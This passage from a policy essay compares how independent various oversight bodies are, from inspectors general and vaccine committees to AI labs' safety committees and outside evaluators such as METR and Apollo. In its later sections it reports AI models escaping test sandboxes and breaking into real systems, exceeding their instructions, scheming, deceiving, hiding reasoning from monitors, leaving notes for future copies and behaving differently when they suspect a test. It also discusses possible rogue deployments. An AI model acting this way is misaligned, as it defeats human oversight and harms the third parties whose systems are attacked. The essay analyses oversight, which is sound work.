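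This is a good argument for a power of removal, but it doesn't fit what happened in 2025. Trump kept Cuffari, the one inspector general with a documented finding of misconduct, and dismissed others without giving a reason. A spokesperson for the budget office called inspectors general "corrupt" and "partisan" but offered no evidence. The office also weakened the council that investigates complaints against them by withholding its funds. A rule requiring specific reasons would let a president remove a bad inspector general but make it harder to remove an inconvenient one. The United States already had such a rule, but there was no effective penalty for breaking it.

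### The EPA's science boards

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. He pointed out that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years. His concern about their independence was reasonable, because a scientist who wants the next grant is in a similar position to an auditor who wants the next contract. But the rule covered only dependence on grants, and it exempted state governments that received them. Scientists could still serve while working for companies that the EPA regulated.

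Courts ruled against the policy in 2020, partly because the EPA had not explained why the ordinary ethics rules were inadequate. By then Pruitt and his successor had replaced many of the members. In March 2021 Michael Regan, the EPA head under Biden, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee and invited them to reapply. In January 2025 Trump's acting EPA head dismissed everyone on the same two bodies, and the Trump administration, like Biden's, called this a reset.

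The clean air committee's advice on soot suggests how much a change of members can matter. In 2019 most members advised the EPA to keep its annual limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and the agency did. In 2022, after Regan had reset the committee, all the members agreed that this limit was too lax, and most favoured one between 8 and 10. The EPA chose 9. Each administration received advice that suited its policy, but the change of members cannot explain the whole difference, because new studies had come out in the meantime.

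The courts have treated a written rule more strictly than a change of personnel. When two of the members Regan had dismissed challenged the new boards, a judge refused to halt the boards' work. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, a Justice Department filing in the vaccine case, argue that judges could review the 2017 bar because it was a single written directive that excluded a whole class of scientists, but that individual appointments are different. If they are right, an official who wants a friendlier board is better off dismissing everyone than writing a policy that a court can review.

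### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. Working groups review the evidence, the committee votes in public, and the CDC's director adopts, changes or rejects the recommendation. Once the director adopts a recommendation, the law requires private insurers and Medicaid to cover the vaccine, and a federal programme uses the committee's list to buy vaccines for children. In Laffont and Tirole's model, findings with such large consequences attract more pressure.

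Without consulting the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, ordered the agency on 27 May 2025 to stop recommending covid vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 committee members, and two days later he began naming new ones. He also removed representatives of medical associations from the committee's working groups, calling the associations special interest groups.

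The new committee then reversed several long-standing recommendations. In June it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative. In September it stopped recommending covid vaccines for routine use and left the decision to each patient and a doctor. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), it also recommended against a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In December it voted 8–3 to make hepatitis B vaccination of newborns an individual decision if the mother tests negative.

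The department adopted the new committee's votes on thimerosal, covid and hepatitis B, but the administration bypassed this committee too. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, after Trump had ordered the department to bring the schedule closer to those of other countries. Nobody asked the committee about most of the changes. Kennedy had chosen its members, so they were likely to agree, but consulting them could still have slowed the decision.

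### What the courts stopped

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments then in place, along with three of the committee's votes and the January schedule. NPR reported that the committee was likely to raise new questions about covid vaccines at a meeting two days after the ruling.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such panels to be balanced, and Murphy reviewed the members' qualifications one by one. In a passage quoted by IFLScience, he wrote that several appeared to lack "any expertise or professional qualifications" related to vaccines. He also ruled against the January schedule because several laws require coverage of the vaccines that this committee recommends, so the CDC could not change the schedule without the committee. The government's lawyers had argued that courts could not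 review such decisions. When Murphy asked, they said this would apply even if the secretary recommended an injection that causes measles.

The administration appealed only the order on appointments, where its case is strongest. Woodward and Zorn argue that the committee's advice is not binding until the CDC's director adopts it, so its membership alone harms no one. They also say that Murphy should have blocked only as many appointments as needed to restore balance, and that the ruling encourages judges to vet the members of every federal advisory committee. Some of the appeal judges seemed sympathetic. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that at a hearing on 6 October the chief judge said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees.

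The order also left the committee without enough members to vote. As of the hearing, it had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. The older vaccine schedule stays in force, but the committee cannot add new vaccines, such as the Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA's advisers backed in June. The court stopped advice that it thought came from an unlawful committee, but it did not reinstate the experts whom Kennedy had dismissed.

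### Whether Kennedy replaced a captured committee

Kennedy justified the dismissals by saying that the old committee was plagued by conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025 that more than 40% of members declared a conflict in 2000, compared with about 5% in 2024. The charge about conflicts of interest was therefore much weaker by the time Kennedy made it.

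Advisers without financial ties can still share the industry's outlook, and people who have spent their careers promoting vaccination may be slow to notice a vaccine's faults. The old committee's habit of recommending vaccines is poor evidence of such bias, however, because the FDA had already found those vaccines safe and effective. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, Kennedy would have to show that the committee's advice had moved away from the public interest and that drug companies had deliberately caused the change. By dismissing all 17 members, he treated those with conflicts of interest the same as those without.

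Kennedy's replacements fit the definition of capture better, although the decision-maker, not an industry, captured the board. Kennedy had opposed vaccines for years, he chose the members, and their votes moved towards his views. He did not have to pressure any of them, and some may have believed everything they said. That is why selecting advisers captures a board more effectively than threatening existing ones. Threats leave resentful people who may leak or resign, and documents like Joe Kent's emails.

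### Which protections slowed anything down

The administration used similar methods on both bodies, but in a different order.

| Method | Inspectors general | Vaccine committee |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | From January 2025 | June 2025 |
| Vacancy | Many posts empty through 2025 | Two days before the first new members |
| Budget and staff | Council's funds withheld in October 2025, staff down 19% by May 2026 | No cut reported |
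| Replacement | From July 2025, eight confirmed by early 2026 | From June 2025 |
| Remit | Access to records refused in 2025 and 2026, attention turned to the states by August 2026 | Bypassed in May 2025 and January 2026 |

The law did not delay removal in either case, but it did slow the replacement of the inspectors general. Kennedy could fill the vaccine committee himself and did so within days. Trump needed Senate confirmation for each new inspector general and meanwhile had to choose acting ones from a short list of career officials. The vacancies were therefore partly a sign that a protection was working, since an acting career official is probably more independent than a confirmed ally, even if neither is secure in the job. Senate confirmation was a weaker check than it looked, because the Senate confirmed most of the nominees despite their ties to the administration.

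Congress's control of spending kept the inspectors general's budgets steady but did not protect their staffing, and departments still refused them records despite the law on access. The laws that tied insurance coverage to the vaccine committee's advice were more effective, though it took more than two months to stop the January schedule. Because of those laws, doctors could show a court that the schedule had caused them a concrete injury. The judge could then suspend the schedule, which is easier than putting a dismissed official back in a job. An inspector general's findings have no comparable legal effect, so an agency that ignores or obstructs the office rarely harms anyone in a way that a court will recognise.

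## Safety committees and ethics boards inside technology companies

Inspectors general are at least backed by statute. When a technology company creates its own risk body, it writes the rules, picks the first members and pays the staff, and it can usually undo all of this without anyone else's approval.

### Google's council, Axon's board and a test in India

Google's external AI council lasted nine days. Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Google wanted the council's eight members to advise on questions such as face recognition and biased algorithms. Within a week, one member had declined the seat and staff were petitioning against another, Time reported. They objected to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender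 people and immigration. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had ever met.

Council member Joanna Bryson described the plan for the first meeting in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019). Members were to spend a day looking for flaws in Google's draft policy on face recognition. Google expected about four days from them at most, including that one. They might have improved the policy, but they could hardly have followed a product through its development. The council failed before it gave any advice, because staff and outsiders objected to members whom Google had chosen by itself.

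The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer and had some influence. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition in body cameras, and Axon agreed. In the spring of 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. That May a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, decided to announce the drones anyway as a defence against school shootings. The board's operating principles required Axon to consult it first, and Barry Friedman, its former chair, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged Rick not to go public" without doing so.

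Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned within a week of the Taser drone announcement, and Axon halted the project at about the same time, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that they had done so for a time.

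The resignations seem to have stopped the plan after the vote failed to, although the plan had drawn other criticism and Axon might have dropped it anyway. But members can resign only once, and most of those who had objected in 2022 were gone by the time Axon bought a maker of military drones, a purchase The Markup reported.

A company can also bypass its risk body. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review AI systems before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Windows Central also reports an allegation that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, kept news of the test to himself, and notes that OpenAI's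 lead counsel disputes the allegations. If the New Yorker's account is right, Microsoft didn't need to capture or overrule the board, because it controlled the search engine and could start the test without asking.

### Who can stop a release now

The leading AI developers have since given some internal bodies the power to block a release, so these bodies are formally no longer purely advisory.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Power over a release | Publicly known to have stopped one |
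|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Can delay or halt it | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Decides jointly with the chief executive | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Must approve only in one kind of case | No |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Google | Approves model releases | No |

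OpenAI's committee has changed the most. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In September Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, became chair. The other three members were also directors from outside OpenAI's management. OpenAI gave the committee authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until safety concerns were dealt with.

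In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made these powers harder to take away. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and needed both officials not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI set the following terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar ones:

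- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can demand safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' profits.
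- OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

Most of these protections exceed what a chief risk officer at a bank usually has. The chair hears of plans early, and an outside official learns of any attempt to weaken the committee. However, the memorandum does not protect the committee's members from removal. The nonprofit's board could replace them, and the two agreements require only two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board.

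Critics disagreed about how much the attorneys general had won. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned over the restructuring, called the rule about the mission "a critical foundational requirement". But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

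In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee looks at safety issues ranging from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee never uses its veto or whether staff fix problems in advance because they know the veto exists.

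At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer helps make the decision as well as assess the risk. In October 2024 the job passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan. Colleagues will find a co-founder hard to ignore, but a co-founder also has a large personal stake in the company's success. The post is not known to have any protection against removal.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose new trustees themselves. In 2026 they added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Their main power is over the seven-member board of directors. In April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority. The Trust can therefore help decide who supervises the chief executive, but this is a slow way to influence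 a particular release, and the trustees usually hear about releases only afterwards. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

Google DeepMind divides safety oversight among several groups. The Launch Review forum approves new models, according to Google (2026), and an AGI Futures Council brings together Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures and works with another internal review group (Google DeepMind, 2025).

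Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, added a section on governance. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the section as thin and the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The Futures Council does at least include people Google's management answers to, but Google does not say the council has a veto.

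### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that internal warnings can change a release comes from OpenAI in September 2026. The trouble began in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the incident review and was regularly briefed on the new security controls.

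In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended some of its training (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That month it also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups (OECD, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, 2026).

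OpenAI paused training again in September, after its agents exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 28 September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than its predecessors, and was more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

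This is fairly good evidence of influence, because OpenAI changed its plan after its researchers reported a problem. The decision was also commercially costly, since it came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

It is much less clear who made the decision. Neither Beaumont nor Jackson mentions the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have ordered the halt privately, or managers may have accepted the researchers' findings without needing a veto. OpenAI was also under unusual outside pressure. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day. Without that pressure, the same test results might have had less influence.

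Jackson approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it, because the next company may decide differently. Developers that have fallen behind have even more reason to release a doubtful model.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Outsiders know much more about Meta's Oversight Board, which publishes its decisions and receives public replies from the company. Reviewing posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads is quite different from testing an AI model, but the board's designers faced the same problem of making a body independent of the company that created it. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether to restore or remove a particular post. The board can only make recommendations on general policy, but Meta must respond to them.

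Members of Meta's Oversight Board are better protected than members of OpenAI's committee. Meta chose the first co-chairs, but trustees formally appoint the members. Under the board's charter, the trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content.

The Oversight Board's weak point is its dependence on Meta for money. Meta pays the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back what it has given, but it can decline to give more. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. In 2026 it reduced the board's funding and reportedly planned more cuts, then added $13 million, according to techyes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026). In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair Carozza welcomed the payment, which secures the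 board's work through 2028. Members can criticize Meta this year without risking that funding, but if they want the board to exist in 2029, they have an incentive similar to that of a contractor who wants to be rehired.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and groups together the 74% that Meta had implemented, was working on, or said it already did. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives a similar figure, about 75%, as the share Meta "implemented". That is a generous reading, because work in progress may stall and the board can't take credit for what Meta was already doing.

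Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). An appendix from Meta sorts 89 of them by current status.

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

Meta had finished half of the recommendations on transparency but only six of the 43 on policy. The 89 recommendations on the list are not a fair sample of everything the board has asked for, since those Meta completed years ago have presumably dropped off. Still, one would expect this pattern if companies find it easier to publish information than to change their rules.

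Meta can change its rules before its Oversight Board can comment on them. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure, but by then they were in force.

The board's binding power over individual posts has probably survived because Meta loses so little by obeying. Restoring one post takes a few minutes, whereas an AI developer that obeys a veto on its best model could lose customers and months of revenue. Such a veto would come under far more pressure, by the logic of Laffont and Tirole's model. Meta's good record of obeying rulings on posts is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a veto.

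### Early knowledge and short deadlines

The main defence of internal bodies is that their members know more and hear about plans sooner. OpenAI's researchers could test GPT-6.1 Astra repeatedly while the company was building it, whereas Google's outside council would have met for a few days in total. Insiders also know which colleague to ask and which results look odd. The most successful risk managers in Hall, Mikes and Millo's study of British banks gained influence in much this way.

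One objection to internal safety bodies is that the leaders who receive their warnings also set their budget, timetable and remit. Reports about OpenAI's testing schedule support this. In 2024 staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before its launch, according to a newspaper report carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

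A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be "more cautious, not less". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved in testing o3 described less thorough work and too few resources, and that sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

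The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change somewhat. Automated tests had become faster, and testers who have already examined several similar models can build on that work. The complaints came from anonymous people, who may have been the unhappiest. But less than a week is shorter than the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for even light automated tests.

A short deadline weakens an assessment without anyone disputing its findings. The testers can honestly report that they found nothing alarming, and the leadership can follow their advice. Nobody has shown that a dangerous OpenAI model passed testing this way, but a shortened test is also less likely to produce evidence of it.

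Breaking up a team may do similar damage. OpenAI moved the Preparedness team's duties to other groups, so the work may well have continued, perhaps closer to the people building the models. But the people doing that work then answer to managers who also have other goals, and no single team is clearly at fault if a risk goes unexamined.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could deal with part of this with its existing powers. It could refuse to approve a major release until testers had worked on the final version for a minimum number of weeks, and only the committee could grant exceptions. It could also disclose, without naming the models, how many releases it had delayed in the previous year. The company's agreement with California already requires it to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, and that report could include the figure.

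## What outside evaluators of AI models have been allowed to see and say

An outside evaluator does not depend on a developer's managers for salary or promotion, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The terms of that permission determine how much the evaluator can learn and how much of that it can publish. METR usually states its terms in its reports, so those reports are the best public evidence of how these arrangements work and how they have changed.

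### The usual arrangement

The developer invites the evaluator, often shortly before a release. The evaluator usually gets access through an API, which lets its software send questions to the model and receive answers. The evaluator writes up the results, and the developer checks the text before publication. The findings often appear in the system card, the developer's description of a new model and its tests.

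METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on roughly these terms, with API access, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. The observations dated from 23 September 2026 and concerned an early version of the model, but METR published them on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later.

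METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR's *Updates* records that it raised about $71 million in commitments from donors in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to refuse fees. But METR still depends on developers for access. It carried out 12 of the 15 model evaluations it lists in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone can download and run.

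### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people tend to group together as "access": what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator has. It combines the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
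|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internal workings, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

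The levels are meant to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for but doesn't define.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about making a weapon and it answers none of them. The model may lack the knowledge, it may be refusing, or it may be concealing what it can do. If the developer supplies a version that wasn't trained to refuse, the evaluator can rule out refusal. Reading the model's reasoning may reveal concealment, and retraining the model on similar questions may bring out a hidden ability. An evaluator with only the public version could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the knowledge when its safeguards are blocking the answers.

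The time evaluators get with a model varies just as much. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluator with four days of white-box access may learn less than one with a month of black-box access, because it takes time to design tests for a particular model and rerun those that fail.

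### The sabotage report of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to criticise the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process, which ran from 20 August to late October. METR read the unredacted report and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability.

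One item on the checklist concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out but still act on them, and monitors that read the reasoning will miss them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the amount might not have been negligible, which its own staff had apparently missed. It then revised parts of its report.

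METR had less success checking whether the answers were true. Anthropic let it arrange private interviews with employees who had not seen the company's responses, but METR had completed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist answers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model, or publish those answers.

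Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that a model with bad aims would reveal them in its written reasoning. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor problems, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR therefore had a clear influence on the report, but it had none on the release because both models were already on sale when the review began.

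### A survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical of the risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show the limits of its ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey closely.

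The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that the model fell short.

Five of the 16 survey participants initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR pointed out that following up only on the alarming answers could bias the result, since employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. The survey's title also named the risk level it was meant to rule in or out. METR saw summaries of the follow-up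 conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion anyway. The model had been public for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. METR's own tests also supported the conclusion. Without that outside evidence, METR wrote, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have disagreed. Some of the best evidence that the release was safe therefore emerged only after the release, so a reviewer working beforehand could not have had it.

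Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, and did neither. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use because outsiders would have noticed if the review never appeared. Anthropic was expected to correct the claim about the survey, so METR wrote one review of the original report and another of the report as it would read after the correction. METR (2026) published both on 8 May and recommended the first to readers, so the criticism would stay public even after Anthropic fixed the error.

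### Four companies at once

METR's next project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered the whole operations of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI rather than a single document. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report.

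METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without any human's knowledge or permission. It found that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR disclosed what it had conceded to get this access. A company could leave at any point before approving its information, and METR would not tell anyone. Four companies appear in the report, and under these terms outsiders cannot know whether a fifth took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR explained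 that its work depends on good relationships with developers. A reader commented below the online summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

This is very close to the self-censorship that Aghion and Tirole predict when a subordinate expects a refusal. It also makes an unused veto weak evidence of an evaluator's freedom. METR's openness about its omissions is evidence against outright capture, because a captured evaluator would have little reason to list them. But readers cannot tell from the report which of the four companies is the most careless.

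None of the four companies is known to have changed a release because of METR's exercise. METR had separated the exercise from releases so that it could examine models employees were already using, but this meant that no release decision depended on the findings.

### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

Over the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. In September Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed, though Anthropic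 said it intended to give METR as long as it needed.

The inquiry had an effect before METR had found anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and identified three incidents. While collecting material for METR in August, its staff found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It also withdrew its earlier explanation that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In a new analysis, it found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real.

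METR can claim some credit for the discovery of the fourth incident, since Anthropic might not have looked at those transcripts again so soon if it hadn't been supplying them to an outsider. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a tally of accepted recommendations would miss this kind of influence. METR is not known to have published its own findings on the four incidents, but it has published a brief investigation of the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, which it features on its home page.

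### Whether a finding has changed a release

Apollo Research gave the clearest advice against a release in 2025, when it told Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because of how often the model schemed and deceived in testing. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading computer viruses, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo had placed the model in extreme situations and thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

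Anthropic published Apollo's advice in its system card when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. It wrote that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions, a fault its staff had also noticed, and that later training had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo warned about, so a tally would count the advice as accepted, even though the company probably would have fixed the fault anyway. When an evaluator tests only an early version, the developer can always say that it has since fixed the problem, and the public has to take the developer's word for it.

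According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so its good conduct proved little. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn more and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model and made clear in the system card that Apollo had not endorsed it. A duty to wait for an evaluator's conclusion would have delayed the release.

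No outside evaluator is publicly known to have stopped a major release. There is better evidence that evaluators have influenced safeguards and documents, including the corrections to Anthropic's reports. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI. A company can act on findings like these without delaying a launch, so by Laffont and Tirole's reasoning it has little reason to suppress them.

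### The promises of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

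Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic would pay for the work itself, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat trial suggests Anthropic was right about that. Under the current arrangement, Accenture still has an incentive to write reports that will get it rehired, and there is no agreed standard yet for judging its work. Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner and helps other companies adopt Claude, so an unfavourable report could damage that partnership as well as the evaluation contract.

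In its spring review of the February risk report, METR wrote that it wanted to end companies' general right of veto and let them only redact sensitive information. By October it had published a policy that lets it disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depend heavily on what is missing. METR also asks developers for evidence on their internal incidents and whether training may be hiding worse ones, whether their agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up their research.

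The negotiations were harder than the public promises suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that, according to these sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, weeks after the promises, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

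Both companies partly disputed this account. Anthropic said that its established evaluators chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that new firms had to let it review and approve their reports until they knew its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a right to approve entire reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can disclose that large cuts were made. Anthropic's exception matters because new firms with no reputation in the field are the evaluators least able to resist pressure.

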